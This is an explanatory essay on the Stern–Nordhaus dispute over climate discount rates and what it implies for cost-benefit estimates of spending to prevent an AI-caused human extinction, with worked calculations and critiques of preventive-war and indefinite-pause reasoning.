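# The Stern–Nordhaus discounting dispute as a precedent for valuing AI catastrophe

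## What was the dispute, and why consult it about AI?

The Stern–Nordhaus dispute, which peaked in 2006 and 2007, was a disagreement among economists over how much the world should spend to limit climate change, and how soon. Nicholas Stern, who led a study for the British government, called for immediate, deep cuts in greenhouse-gas emissions. William Nordhaus of Yale University, who had built one of the first computer models linking the world economy and the climate, recommended modest cuts that would tighten over the century. They disagreed about several things, including how much damage warming would do, but most of the gap between their recommendations came from discounting, the practice of giving costs and benefits less weight the later they arrive.

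Some economists now similarly ask how much it is worth spending to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe that kills most or all people or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Answering usually requires deciding how much weight to give the welfare of people who do not yet exist. Climate economists have argued about that weight since the early 1990s, and their debate is the most developed precedent.

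### Present value

Money in hand can earn interest, so a pound today is worth more than a pound next year even when prices stay the same. Ackerman (2007) illustrates this in *Debating Climate Economics*, a review of the controversy for Friends of the Earth that mostly takes Stern's side. At an interest rate of 3%, £100 today becomes £103 in a year, so £103 due in a year has a present value of £100.

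The adjustment is trivial over a year but compounds over a century. At 3% a year, £100 due in 100 years has a present value of about £5.20, which is £100 divided by 1.03 a hundred times. Economists call the multiplier, here 0.052, the discount factor, and often write it as e^(−rt), where r is the yearly rate and t is the number of years. That version compounds continuously and gives £4.98, which is close enough for any purpose below. All the rates in the dispute are real rates, with inflation already taken out.

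### Discounting goods and discounting welfare

There are two reasons to value a future pound less than a present one. Its recipient may be richer than people are now, so an extra pound would do less good. Or the person deciding may care less about welfare just because it comes later. Only the first reason is compatible with treating everyone who will ever live as equally important.

In his reply to Stern, *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006), Nordhaus insisted on distinguishing the consumption discount rate, r, which marks down future goods or money, from the pure rate of time preference, δ, which marks down future welfare merely for being later. He called δ "the social discount rate", a label that many other economists give to r, and readers who miss this can wrongly conclude that Stern did not discount future money at all.

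The link between the two rates is the Ramsey formula, which takes its name from Frank Ramsey, who published a mathematical theory of saving in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

Here g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η (eta) is the elasticity of marginal utility, which measures how fast an extra unit of consumption loses value as people get richer.

The derivation is short. An appendix to the *Stern Review*, the British government study, sets it out roughly as follows.

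1. Let a person who consumes c have welfare c^(1−η)/(1−η), or log c when η = 1. An extra unit of consumption then adds c^(−η) to that person's welfare.
2. Let consumption grow at the rate g. After t years it is e^(gt) times as large as today, so the extra unit adds e^(−ηgt) times as much welfare as it would today.
3. Now weight welfare at date t by e^(−δt), for pure time preference.
4. Multiply the two. A unit of consumption at date t counts for e^(−(δ+ηg)t) of a unit today, and that weight falls at the rate δ + ηg each year.

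The ηg term can greatly reduce the value of a future dollar, even when people in the future matter as much as people today. By Nordhaus's arithmetic, Stern's own growth forecast implies that average consumption will rise from $7,600 a person in 2006 to about $94,000 in 2200, a twelvefold increase. If η = 1, an extra dollar for someone in 2200 does a twelfth as much good as an extra dollar now. If η = 2, it does about 1/150 as much.

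The three quantities on the right of the formula are of different kinds. Growth is a forecast and can be wrong. If consumption per person stays constant, the second term is zero and r equals δ. If consumption falls, r can be negative, which makes a pound later worth more than a pound now.

The elasticity η is harder to determine because, in the Ramsey framework, one number represents both aversion to inequality between people and a person's own aversion to risk, as Weitzman (2007) pointed out in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*. As a measure of inequality aversion, η = 0 means that a pound is worth the same whoever gets it. If η = 1, a 1% rise in income is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one. Above 1, the same percentage rise is worth more to the poor person. Since growth makes later generations richer, a planner who strongly dislikes inequality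 will do less for them.

Stern and his colleagues held that only the chance that future people will not exist could justify setting the remaining term, δ, above zero. They read e^(−δt) as the probability that humanity still exists after t years, and δ as a constant yearly risk of extinction from causes outside the policy under study, such as a meteorite. The risk of human extinction was therefore part of the climate dispute from the beginning, through δ, the smallest number in the formula.

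### From Cline to Weitzman

The dispute began before the *Stern Review*. In 1992 William Cline published *The Economics of Global Warming*, which discounted the future much as Stern later would. That November Nordhaus published results in *Science* from DICE, his model of the world economy and climate. DICE calculates the path of investment and emissions cuts that gives the greatest discounted welfare, and Nordhaus set its pure rate of time preference at 3% a year. Over the following decade most modellers were closer to Nordhaus. They tended to find that the best policy starts with small cuts and tightens as societies grow richer, a pattern Nordhaus called the "climate-policy ramp".

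In July 2005 Gordon Brown, then Britain's finance minister, asked Stern to review the economics of climate change. Stern was a public-finance economist who had been chief economist of the World Bank and now headed the Government Economic Service. Ackerman remarked that this was "not a background that suggested he would make radical new departures". The Review, close to 700 pages long, came out on 30 October 2006. Stern's team estimated that unchecked warming would cost the equivalent of at least 5%, and perhaps 20%, of world output every year, "now and forever", while preventing the worst of it would cost about 1%.

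Nordhaus dated his reply 17 November 2006, eighteen days later. It circulated as a working paper in December, and a journal version followed in 2007. He thought the Review was impressive, but that it was a political document that had not gone through outside review. He traced its "radical revision" of climate economics to a single assumption, a near-zero δ. He mentioned Cline's book in a footnote as the Review's early precursor.

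Martin Weitzman of Harvard University published his own assessment in September 2007, in the *Journal of Economic Literature*. He agreed with Nordhaus about what drove Stern's numbers and was sceptical of them. But he thought economists were much less sure of the right discount rate than they usually admitted, and that a small chance of ruin might justify some of Stern's conclusions on different grounds.

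Nordhaus, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2018, died on 30 October 2026, as his long-time associate Gary Yohe recorded in *Remembering William D. Nordhaus* (2026). The Stern Review had appeared exactly twenty years earlier. By the time Nordhaus died, his model had "underpinned dozens of regulations around the world", Lydia DePillis wrote in The New York Times' *William Nordhaus Dies; Nobel Winner Influenced Climate Policy*. Four weeks after the death, Stern maintained in *The lessons of my 2006 landmark climate review matter more than ever* (2026) that his conclusion about the costs of inaction was "even stronger now".

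### The numbers on each side

The table gives the main parameter choices. The last column shows what £100 due in a century is worth today if the rate stays constant.

| Source of the values | δ | η | g | r | £100 in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern's team | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | £24.66 |
| UK Treasury guidance | 1.5% | 1 | 2% | 3.5% | £3.02 |
| Nordhaus, simplified | 3% | 1 | 2% | 5% | £0.67 |
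| Weitzman's "trio of twos" | 2% | 2 | 2% | 6% | £0.25 |

Stern's 1.4% is the rate his central values imply. He did not apply it everywhere, because his model let growth vary between scenarios. The second row comes from the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for appraising public projects, so Stern's team, working inside the Treasury, used a much lower rate than the Treasury's own guidance. That guidance also lowers the rate in stages, to 2.5% after 75 years, so its true figure in the last column is somewhat higher. Nordhaus's row is a textbook simplification from one of his footnotes. In DICE, δ starts at 3% and falls to about 1% over 300 years.

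The three values in Weitzman's row are his "rough point-guesstimate" of what most economists would accept. He declined to defend them and used them to show how much the choice of values matters. Raising the discount rate from 1.4% to 6% cuts the present value of a loss a century away by a factor of about 100. Reducing the estimated damage a hundredfold would have the same effect, and few scientific uncertainties about the climate are that large.

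Stern's δ of 0.1% is the number most directly relevant to an AI estimate. If it is read as a yearly risk of extinction, humanity has a 90.5% chance of surviving the next 100 years. Stern's team thought even that risk looked high, given how long the species has lasted, but kept the figure. Nordhaus called it "only vaguely justified", and Ackerman, who was on Stern's side, called it arbitrary. They had a point, but it made little difference to climate policy, where changing δ from 0.1% to zero matters far less than changing it from 0.1% to 3%. The exact figure matters more when estimating the value of preventing extinction, because the probability of extinction is a main input.

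The same r can come from very different ethical views, so the table does not rank the economists by how much they cared about posterity. Weitzman noted that δ = 0 with η = 3 and 2% growth also gives 6%, so a planner who counts all generations equally can discount money as steeply as one who does not. Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist, took nearly this position. He accepted Stern's δ but objected that η = 1 gave too little weight to the poor, and he proposed a value between 2 and 4. With Stern's growth rate, that range gives an r between 2.7% and 5.3%.

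Anyone who fixes r and g by observation, as Nordhaus wanted to, can choose only one of δ and η, because the other then follows. With a 5% return on capital and 2% growth, setting η to 1 makes δ 3%, while setting δ to 0 makes η 2.5. Nordhaus complained that Stern had picked a low δ and a low η together, which gave an r below any he could find in the market. The deepest argument in the dispute is a separate one, about whether to settle an ethical question with a market return.

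### How much the two sides shared

Stern and Nordhaus agreed on a good deal despite their heated exchange. Nordhaus judged the Review's results "fundamentally correct in sign if not in size". Both men treated climate policy as a cost-benefit problem, weighing the cost of cutting emissions against the damage the cuts would prevent. Nordhaus described the structure of his model, DICE, as identical to that of the Review's analysis, so he could put Stern's δ into DICE and see how the results changed.

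Stern and Nordhaus both favoured acting on climate change, and they also wanted the same instrument, a carbon price. Stern's team called for a price that would be comparable across the world, so that whoever burns fuel pays for the harm it does. Nordhaus praised this recommendation and complained that most political discussion of the climate left it out. He said that even his gradual policy would go far beyond what the world was then doing. He also criticised the Bush administration, which had rejected binding limits on emissions, for having no economic analysis to support its position.

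The agreement on method had limits. Stern's team warned that discounting is a tool for small changes around a given path of growth. To compare two very different futures, they wrote, one has to add up total welfare along each. Weitzman, by contrast, found the Review evasive about how far its conclusions rested on its formal model and how far on a looser sense that high warming was too dangerous to risk. The warning about small changes is much harder to dismiss when one of the two futures contains no people than when a policy lowers future incomes by a few per cent.

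### What goes into an estimate for AI

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has estimated how much to spend on reducing the existential risk from AI. According to Gilson (2026), he considers two ways AI could lead to human extinction. The power to kill everyone, perhaps through a virus engineered with AI, could fall into the wrong hands, or a superhuman AI could itself wipe out humanity, possibly without malice. His estimates are very large. Sceptics of such scenarios have drawn on the climate precedent too. In *AI Economics Must Avoid The Ethical Mistakes Of Climate Economics*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, dismissed talk of an "AI apocalypse" as fear-mongering and held up climate economics as an example to avoid.

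Whoever does the sum, it needs four ingredients:

- p, the probability of the catastrophe over some stated period if nobody spends the extra money;
- f, the share of that probability which the spending would remove;
- C, the cost of the spending;
- V, the present value of what the catastrophe would destroy.

The spending passes a cost-benefit test if p × f × V is greater than C, where p × f is the reduction in the probability of catastrophe that the money buys. Because there is no record of averted AI catastrophes, f is usually the least certain of the four quantities. It therefore often helps to calculate the smallest reduction that would still be worth the money. This break-even risk reduction equals C/V.

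Suppose, using invented figures, that a programme costs $50 billion and the loss it could prevent has a present value of $500 trillion. The programme breaks even if it lowers the probability of the loss by one in 10,000. If someone else chose a higher discount rate that cut the present value to $50 trillion, the programme would have to lower the probability by one in 1,000 to break even.

Whether the tenfold disagreement about V changes the decision depends on p and f. If the probability of catastrophe is 1% and the programme would remove a fifth of it, the cut is one in 500, and the programme passes at either discount rate. If it would remove only a fiftieth, the cut is one in 5,000, and the programme passes at the lower rate but fails at the higher one.

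The discount rate affects this sum almost entirely through V. It does not affect p or f, and it barely affects C if the money is spent in the next few years. It affects V twice, first because the catastrophe lies some years ahead, and again because the losses then continue for as long as people would otherwise have lived.

The amount of discounting depends on what V contains. One version counts only people alive today and values their lives by what they would pay for small cuts in their own risk of death. Another adds the welfare of every later generation, which makes δ matter a great deal. The ηg term is harder to apply, because it discounts a future pound on the grounds that its owner will be richer, and after an extinction there would be no owner.

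Stern's interpretation of δ also raises an accounting problem. He meant δ to cover only extinction risks that the policy under study cannot affect. AI safety spending is meant to change the risk from AI, so in an appraisal of that spending, the risk belongs in p. Anyone who also includes it in δ, as a fixed background hazard, assumes from the start that no one can reduce part of that risk.

Stern, Nordhaus and Weitzman developed their positions on discounting for damage that builds up over centuries, and they expected most people to survive and grow richer. How much of what they established still holds for a catastrophe that could come soon, could be permanent and could kill everyone?

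## What follows from each choice of discount rate?

The climate dispute's usefulness as a guide to an estimate for AI depends partly on how much of the dispute came from the discount rate itself. Weitzman isolated that part by reducing the climate problem to two dates, the present and about a century from now. In his version, the world can give up 1% of its GDP today to avoid losing 5% of GDP at the later date. Those are roughly Stern's figures for the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from not cutting them.

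### One per cent now or five per cent later

The 5% comes out of an economy that has grown at the rate g for a hundred years, and the planner then discounts it at the rate r. The ratio of benefit to cost is therefore

B/C = 5 × e^(100(g − r))

Growth and discounting pull in opposite directions, so what matters is the gap between the two rates. By the Ramsey formula, that gap is

r − g = δ + (η − 1)g

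If η = 1, the growth term drops out and the gap between r and g equals δ. Stern's δ of 0.1% then gives a ratio of 5 × e^(−0.1), or about 4.5, and the project passes easily. If r is 6% and g is 2%, the ratio is 5 × e^(−4), a little under 0.1, and the project fails badly.

Stern's η matters here as much as his δ. A planner with η = 1 and a δ near zero treats 1% of GDP as worth about the same in any year, however rich the world becomes. Almost any project that gives up a small percentage of GDP now to save a larger one later will then pass a cost-benefit test. Weitzman called this "stacking the deck". Raising either parameter alone would reverse the result. With 2% growth, the benefit-cost ratio is 0.61 if η rises to 2 and δ stays at 0.1%, and 0.68 if δ rises to 2% and η stays at 1.

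The two ratios differ by a factor of about 50, half the hundredfold difference that the same discount rates produce for a fixed sum. The difference is smaller because an economy that grows at 2% a year is twice as large after a century as one that grows at 1.3%, so a 5% loss is also twice as large.

Disagreements about damage and cost affect the result less than the discount rate does. According to Weitzman, most studies put the loss a century from now between 0 and 3% of GDP. He also suspected that Stern's programme would cost at least twice the stated 1%. Even with a 3% loss and a 2% cost, the benefit-cost ratio at Stern's rates would be about 1.4, so the programme would still be worthwhile. With r at 6% and g at 2%, the loss a century from now would have to reach about 55% of GDP to justify spending 1% to avoid it.

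The example leaves out much, including the long lag between emissions and warming, everything after the first century, and any small chance that the economy collapses.

### Three runs of one model

Nordhaus made a similar comparison with a full model, DICE, which he had updated with data for 2005. His 2006 working paper reports three runs. Each finds the optimal carbon price, the charge at which the cost of cutting one more ton of emissions equals the damage the cut prevents. The 2007 journal article revised several of the results, but the figures below come from the working paper unless marked otherwise.

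Nordhaus's first run used his usual assumptions and gave a price of $17.12 per ton of carbon in 2005, rising to $84 in 2050 and $270 in 2100. A ton of carbon makes about 3.7 tons of carbon dioxide, so the starting price is under $5 per ton of carbon dioxide. In the model, emissions cuts began at 6% and reached 25% by 2100, and the world warmed by about 1.8°C over the century.

In the second run, Nordhaus changed only δ, setting it to Stern's 0.1%. The 2005 carbon price rose to $159, and the best policy cut emissions by half by 2015. Stern's team had put the damage from a ton of carbon at $311, about 18 times the price in the first run. Changing δ therefore accounts for a factor of nine of that difference, leaving a factor of two. Nordhaus said he could not trace the causes of the remainder because the two teams had used different models.

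The third run kept δ at 0.1% but raised η to 2.25, and the price fell back to $19.55.

| Run | δ | η | Carbon price in 2005 | r at 2% growth | r at zero growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual assumptions | 3%, slowly falling | 1 | $17.12 | 5% | 3% |
| Stern's δ | 0.1% | 1 | $159 | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Stern's δ, higher η | 0.1% | 2.25 | $19.55 | 4.6% | 0.1% |

The last two columns apply the Ramsey formula to the starting values and are not output from DICE. They show why the first and third prices are so close. The planner in the third run gives people in 2100 nearly the same weight as people today, but an η of 2.25 makes the planner reluctant to have people today, who are poorer, pay for benefits to people in 2100. Capital also earns a high return in this run, so it is better to invest in other things first and cut emissions more deeply later. Someone who rejects almost all pure time preference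 can therefore still arrive at Nordhaus's gradual policy.

Nordhaus set η to 2.25 because, with δ at 0.1%, that value made the model match observed growth, saving and returns on capital. When he built DICE, he had instead fixed η and chosen δ to fit the data. His software could then solve the model only with η at 1, which required a δ of 3% to match the data. The 3% was therefore partly a result of this software limit, though critics attacked it as a judgement about posterity.

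A high η also implies that rich people alive today should give more to poor people. In *Reflections on the Stern Review (1)*, a reply to critics, Stern and three co-authors (Dietz, Hope and colleagues, 2007) calculated that if one person has five times the resources of another and η = 2, an extra unit is worth 25 times as much to the poorer one. A transfer from the richer person would then be justified even if 95% of it were lost on the way. At η = 2.25, the extra unit is worth 37 times as much. To be consistent, an economist who uses the third run to defend gradual climate policy should also favour very large transfers from rich to poor now.

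The match between the first and third runs also depends on continued growth, as the last column of the table shows. If consumption per person shrank by 1% a year, r would be 2% in the first run and about −2.2% in the third. So two planners who recommend the same carbon price for a world that gets steadily richer could disagree sharply about a danger that might end growth.

### How distant damage became a loss "now and forever"

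The *Stern Review* summarised the harm from climate change as a loss of up to 20% of consumption, "now and forever". Nordhaus examined the underlying estimates for the scenario with high warming, catastrophes and damage outside the market economy. He found average losses of less than 1% of world output in 2050, 2.9% in 2100 and 13.8% in 2200. The *Review*'s summary figure for the same scenario was 14.4%, larger than the loss in any of those years, and further adjustments raised it to 20%.

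The summary figure is a kind of annuity. Stern's team calculated total discounted welfare in a world with climate damage, then found the constant percentage cut in consumption, starting immediately and lasting forever, that would reduce welfare to the same level in a world without the damage. The method dates from work by James Mirrlees and Stern in 1972. Sterner and Persson thought in *An Even Sterner Review* (2008) that it had confused many readers. The word "now" did not mean that anyone was losing 14.4% of consumption in 2006. Nordhaus judged the estimated loss for that year to be zero.

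A rough calculation reproduces most of the result. When η = 1, the constant cut is close to an average of the yearly percentage losses, with the loss after t years weighted by δe^(−δt). Assume that the loss is zero in 2006 and 1% in 2050, rises linearly between each estimate and the next through the two later ones, and stays at 13.8% after 2200. With δ at 0.1%, the average is then about 12%, and more than 90% of that comes from the years after 2200. With δ at 3%, the average is about 1%.

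The remaining two points or so probably come from factors this sum omits. Stern's team averaged welfare over many simulated futures, which gives extra weight to the worst ones. A growing population would also add weight to later dates.

The headline figure therefore rested mainly on what the team assumed about the 23rd century and beyond. Nordhaus complained that some of the damage estimates came from his earlier work with Joseph Boyer. The two had warned that their projections past 2100 were particularly unreliable. Dietz and colleagues conceded that with η = 1 and δ = 0.1%, the sum of welfare over an infinite future only just converges, which puts a strong weight on distant damage. But they said the modelling had always been supplementary. Their main argument was that anyone who looked at the likely physical effects, such as changes in water supply, sea level and extreme weather, would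 readily pay about 1% of GDP to avoid most of them. That is a reasonable argument for the policy, but it doesn't support the 20% figure.

### The wrinkle

To show how odd these weights could be, Nordhaus imagined that scientists had discovered a "wrinkle" in the climate system that would permanently reduce world output by 0.01% from 2200 onwards, and that a single payment today would prevent it. By his calculation, Stern's assumptions would justify paying 15% of a year's world consumption, about $7 trillion, which he called "completely absurd".

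With a constant population, the sum comes to about half as much. Because η = 1, losing 0.01% of consumption lowers welfare by 0.0001 a year however rich people are. Adding up those losses from year 200 onwards, with a δ of 0.001, gives

0.0001 × e^(−0.2) / 0.001 = 0.082

Giving up a share x of consumption for one year is a loss of −ln(1 − x) in the same units. The two are equal when x is 7.9%.

Nordhaus did not publish his calculation, but population growth would explain the gap. DICE multiplies the welfare of each generation by the number of people in it. If twice as many people are alive after 2200 as today, the loss doubles to 0.164 and the justified payment becomes 15.1% of a year's consumption. The 2007 article made the wrinkle ten times as large, at 0.1%, and put the payment at 56%, which matches the calculation with a constant population.

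Either version makes his point, and the payment is large almost entirely because the loss lasts so long. At a δ of 0.1%, an endless stream of equal yearly benefits is worth 1,000 times one year's benefit, and the part that comes after the first two centuries is worth 819 times. A yearly loss of 0.01% multiplied by 819 is about 8%. This makes the payment seem less bizarre, but justifying it still requires confidence that the wrinkle will last for centuries and that nobody in the 23rd century will find a cheaper way to remove it.

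The result also depends heavily on the parameters chosen. Dietz and colleagues cited the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave civilisation an even chance of surviving the 21st century, and calculated that this is equivalent to a discount rate (δ) of 0.7% a year. At that rate, with η still at 1 and a constant population, the wrinkle would justify a payment of 0.35% of a year's consumption. With δ back at 0.1%, Stern's growth rate, and the η of 2.25 from the third DICE run, the justified payment is about 0.02%. The objection therefore counts much more against Stern's combination of δ and η than against the principle that all generations matter equally.

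Nordhaus took a lesson about method from Tjalling Koopmans, one of the founders of modern growth theory. He quoted Koopmans as warning against choosing "[a social discount rate]" before knowing what the alternatives imply. The bracketed words are Nordhaus's, and they narrow the original. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Koopmans warned against choosing "an optimality criterion" in advance, which covers the whole rule for ranking possible futures, including η and the treatment of population. He was describing "logical experiments" in which he applied different criteria to a simple model of technology and population growth and looked at what each one implied. He thought that people might reasonably choose between principles by their results.

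The broader version fits the wrinkle better, since δ is only one of the assumptions behind the 15%. It also applies to high rates. Suppose δ stays at 3% with η = 1, and the danger is that world consumption will halve in 2200 and never recover. By the same method, people today should pay at most 5.6% of one year's consumption to prevent this. Many people would find that at least as hard to accept as paying 8% to remove the wrinkle.

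### Hair triggers and preventive wars

Nordhaus then supposed that the wrinkle had only a 10% chance of existing. Stern's assumptions would still justify an insurance premium of almost 2% of current income, or $1 trillion. Conventional discounting would justify a premium of 0.0002%, or roughly $90 million at the level of world consumption Nordhaus's figures imply. If the wrinkle would begin in 2400 instead of 2200, the conventional premium would fall to 0.0000003%, or about $140,000, while the premium on Stern's assumptions would hardly change.

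Nordhaus wrote that a near-zero δ puts present decisions on a "hair-trigger". When each percentage point of probability is worth about $100 billion, a small revision to a speculative forecast moves an enormous sum. Scientists will almost certainly revise a forecast for the year 2200 many times before then.

This is a good reason to distrust precise premiums, but it does not mean that a planner with a low δ must act on every alarming forecast. The calculation shows what removing the wrinkle is worth, but not when to pay for it. With η = 1 and δ at 0.1%, giving up a certain percentage of consumption reduces welfare by about as much in 2050 as it does today. Waiting for better evidence therefore sacrifices little welfare unless the problem becomes harder to fix in the meantime. Dietz and colleagues argued that climate change does become harder to fix, because greenhouse gases accumulate and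 carbon dioxide stays in the air for a century or more. The same would be true of AI if a catastrophe could happen before better evidence was available.

In his last example, Nordhaus suggested that military planners who gave the distant future nearly full weight might attack now because of nuclear proliferation a century ahead, a shift in the balance of power two centuries ahead, or even "speculative futuristic technologies three centuries ahead". He doubted that the world would long survive such calculations. The Cato Institute's *Nordhaus vs Stern* repeated the argument with approval, and its author claimed to have made it several years earlier.

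A low δ gives more weight to distant threats, but also to the distant consequences of starting a war, which could include retaliation, arms races and a precedent for further attacks. Counting only the threat would be an error that no discount rate can correct. The example does show how much damage a confident mistake could do. Under conventional discounting, a false belief about the 24th century has almost no influence on policy, whereas under Stern's values it could be decisive.

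### The same objection to arguments about AI

Some arguments about extinction go much further than Stern did. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying technological progress by more than ten million years. If δ is zero and humanity could flourish for a billion years, a one-point reduction is worth 1% of that future, or ten million years. The same reasoning seems to justify pausing AI for almost any length of time, provided that the pause makes the eventual technology slightly safer.

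Critics treat the conclusion as evidence that the premises are flawed, much as Nordhaus did with the wrinkle example. Some utilitarians accept the conclusion. We should check how much of the claim comes from the discount rate before taking either side.

Suppose that a delay of D years would raise humanity's chance of surviving the arrival of advanced AI from 90% to 91%, and that the years spent waiting are worth nothing. Discounting reduces the value of everything after the delay by the factor e^(−δD). The delay is worthwhile as long as

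0.91 × e^(−δD) > 0.90

which means that D must be less than about 0.011/δ. With Stern's δ of 0.1%, the longest worthwhile delay is 11 years. At 1% it is about 13 months, and at 3% a little over four months. If the years of waiting have some value, as they surely do, the limits are longer.

The 11 years are easy to understand if δ is a risk of extinction, as Stern interprets it. At 0.1% a year, other dangers reduce the chance of survival by one percentage point in about a decade, so a longer pause would lose more safety than it gained. Bostrom's ten million years therefore requires an extremely long future and almost no risk of extinction from anything else during the wait, as well as equal concern for all generations.

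The worry about preventive war is harder to answer. If δ is 0.1% and the population stays at 8 billion, the future is worth 1,000 years of life for 8 billion people, or 8 trillion life-years. Reducing the chance of imminent extinction by one in a million is then worth 8 million life-years, as many as 200,000 people would lose if each died 40 years early. A government that trusted this calculation might attack a rival's AI laboratories to achieve that reduction, even if it expected up to 200,000 deaths. A conventional δ of 3% lowers the limit to about 7,000 deaths, but the calculation could still favor an attack.

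The weak point in such a calculation is the assumed one-in-a-million reduction in extinction risk. Nobody can measure a war's effect on that risk so precisely, and it is not clear that a war would lower it at all. An attack might slow one project while pushing others to work faster and in secret. If the attack raised the risk by one in a million, the same arithmetic would count another 8 million life-years against it.

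Some people who think that future generations matter equally still want a small positive discount rate, because they argue that forecasts get worse with distance and plans should favour outcomes that people can foresee and influence. This would avoid the most extreme conclusions of a zero rate, but a constant positive rate also has extreme conclusions. If people 5,000 years ago had discounted welfare at 1% a year, all 8 billion people alive now would together have counted for less than two trillionths of one person living then, and even a slight benefit to that person would have justified sacrificing everyone alive today.

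The two sides also disagree about whether the future keeps getting harder to predict the further ahead we look. Those who favour a zero rate for the very long run often expect that a particular set of values or institutions will become permanent, and that the future after that will be fairly predictable. Sceptics find such a "lock-in" speculative and think it must be harder to predict the world in a billion years than in a thousand.

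A possible compromise is to tie the rate to the expected pace of change, so that it rises while AI is transforming the world and falls towards zero once technology has stabilised. This describes ignorance better than a constant rate does, but it still produces very large numbers. Discounting at 5% a year for 50 years and at zero afterwards would reduce the weight of the later future to about 8%, so one per cent of a billion-year future would still be worth about 800,000 years of present welfare.

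## Should the discount rate come from ethics or from markets?

Judging discount rates by their results, as Koopmans advised, rules out some extreme values but leaves a wide range. Economists have tried to narrow it with two main approaches, called prescriptive and descriptive. The terms come from a chapter by Kenneth Arrow, William Cline, Joseph Stiglitz and three co-authors in the 1995 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. The prescriptive approach starts from how people ought to value effects on future generations. The descriptive approach starts from the choices people actually make between the present and the future, such as how much they save and what return they require on an investment.

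The two camps had already formed by then. Cline had argued on ethical grounds for a δ of zero, which with η at 1.5 and growth of 1% gave him an r of 1.5%. Nordhaus wanted r to match the return on capital. Weitzman thought Stern and his critics were repeating the same argument more than a decade later.

Both approaches can produce high or low discount rates. Cline also defended his 1.5% rate on descriptive grounds, because safe US Treasury bills had historically paid about 1% a year after inflation. Dasgupta started from ethics and a δ as low as Stern's, but his higher η could still raise r above 5%.

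### Why a date of birth should not matter

In the 1928 paper from which the formula derives, Frank Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments just because they come later, and attributed the practice to weak imagination. He still worked out how a positive δ would affect saving.

In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), the economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that distance in time, like distance in space, does not make a harm matter less. Someone who carelessly shoots an arrow into a distant wood and wounds a stranger cannot use the stranger's distance as an excuse. Cowen and Parfit thought that a long delay before the injury was no better an excuse.

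Cowen and Parfit then considered the usual reasons for discounting. Future people may be richer, forecasts may be wrong, and money might earn a good return elsewhere. Any of these can justify doing less for the future in a particular case, but none depends on the date itself. Future people might be poorer, and some distant effects, such as the radioactivity of nuclear waste, are easier to predict than next year's share prices. They concluded that an analyst should count each reason where it applies and give no weight to time as such. The Ramsey formula already accounts for changes in wealth through ηg.

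John Broome, an economist who became a philosopher, reached a similar view in *Counting the Cost of Global Warming* (1992) by separating goods from wellbeing. A tonne of grain may do less good in 2100 than today, because people will probably have more to eat, but a year of healthy life does as much good to the person who lives it at either date. So the rate at which people trade present grain for future grain doesn't tell us how to weigh present lives against future ones. Stern's team took the same position, except for a small discount for the risk of extinction.

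Nordhaus objected that ethics supports more than one answer, and he sketched three alternatives. Each generation might owe its successors at least as much capital as it inherited, counting nature and knowledge as capital. Following the philosopher John Rawls, society might instead do the best it can for the poorest generation, which would mean consuming more now because later generations will be richer. Or it might prepare for the worst possible future, perhaps by stockpiling vaccines and grain.

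This is a fair objection to how Stern adds up welfare, but a weak objection to his δ, because none of the three rules gives people less weight for being born later. The rules also differ more over extinction than over climate change. Under the Rawlsian rule, losing many rich future generations would hardly matter if the present generation is the poorest. The rule of preparing for the worst path would put preventing extinction ahead of almost everything else.

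### The case for market rates

The descriptive case rests partly on opportunity cost. Money spent on emissions cuts could instead fund education and public health in poorer countries, which Weitzman noted have often returned well over 10% a year.

Suppose a government can spend £1 billion on preventing £10 billion of damage a century from now. At Stern's 1.4%, the damage has a present value of about £2.5 billion, so the project passes a cost-benefit test. But £1 billion invested at 5% would grow to £148 billion over the same century. People living then would much prefer the investment, and so should anyone today who cares about them. This argument holds even if δ is zero, because a planner who weights all generations equally still has reason to choose the investment that does the most for later ones.

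The argument for market rates requires someone to invest the money for future generations, and later generations to leave it alone for a hundred years. It also assumes that money can make up for the damage. Weitzman doubted that ordinary saving could compensate people for a radically altered natural world, and nobody can compensate the victims of an extinction.

A second argument for market rates is about who should decide. Weitzman said that part of the discipline of economics is keeping one's own taste for apples over oranges separate from other people's. He accused Cline and Stern of making "philosopher-king" judgements about δ instead of trying to infer it from the public's behaviour. He admitted that this would be hard, but thought a good-faith attempt might have reassured the public that economists were not imposing their own values.

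Cowen and Parfit had answered a version of this charge fifteen years earlier. They separated the question of whether a community is right to care less about later people from the question of whether its government should overrule a majority that does. Respect for democracy is relevant only to the second question. A voter still deciding the first learns nothing from hearing that most voters discount. Stern's report also overruled nobody, since ministers and voters were free to reject it. Weitzman's complaint has more force when an economist puts a contested δ deep inside a model and presents the result as a technical finding.

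### How much would Stern's values make people save?

If δ = 0.1% and η = 1 are the right values for climate policy, they should also be right for other choices between present and future. Nordhaus examined this implication by running his DICE model with Stern's δ. The world's net saving rate almost doubled, which meant cutting current consumption by about 14%, or $6 trillion a year. He asked whether Indians and Africans should bear the cut. If Americans bore it alone, they would have to give up four-fifths of their consumption. The people who benefited would be far richer, since even with severe climate damage, the Review's own projections implied average consumption of about $81,000 a person in 2200, more than ten times the level in 2006.

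This objection is moral, even though the economist who made it wanted to take the discount rate from markets. It concerns how much poor people should give up for rich ones, so it is a reason to raise η but not to change δ.

Weitzman found a more surprising result with a simple formula for a hypothetical family dynasty that owns wealth W and earns a constant return r.

1. The family's income is rW. If it saves a share s, its wealth grows at the rate sr.
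2. Consumption is the rest of the income, so it also grows at sr. That makes g = sr.
3. Putting this into the Ramsey formula gives r = δ + ηsr.
4. Solving for the saving rate gives s = (r − δ)/(ηr).

With Stern's values and a return of 5%, the family saves 98% of its income. As δ approaches zero, the share it saves approaches 100%, whatever the return. Weitzman called this a *reductio ad absurdum*.

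But the formula gives high figures for almost everyone. With Nordhaus's simplified values, δ = 3% and η = 1, the family saves 40%. One reason is that saving is the family's only way to become richer, whereas in a real economy new technology raises incomes even if nobody saves more. The formula also assumes that every extra pound earns the same return, but returns normally fall as capital accumulates.

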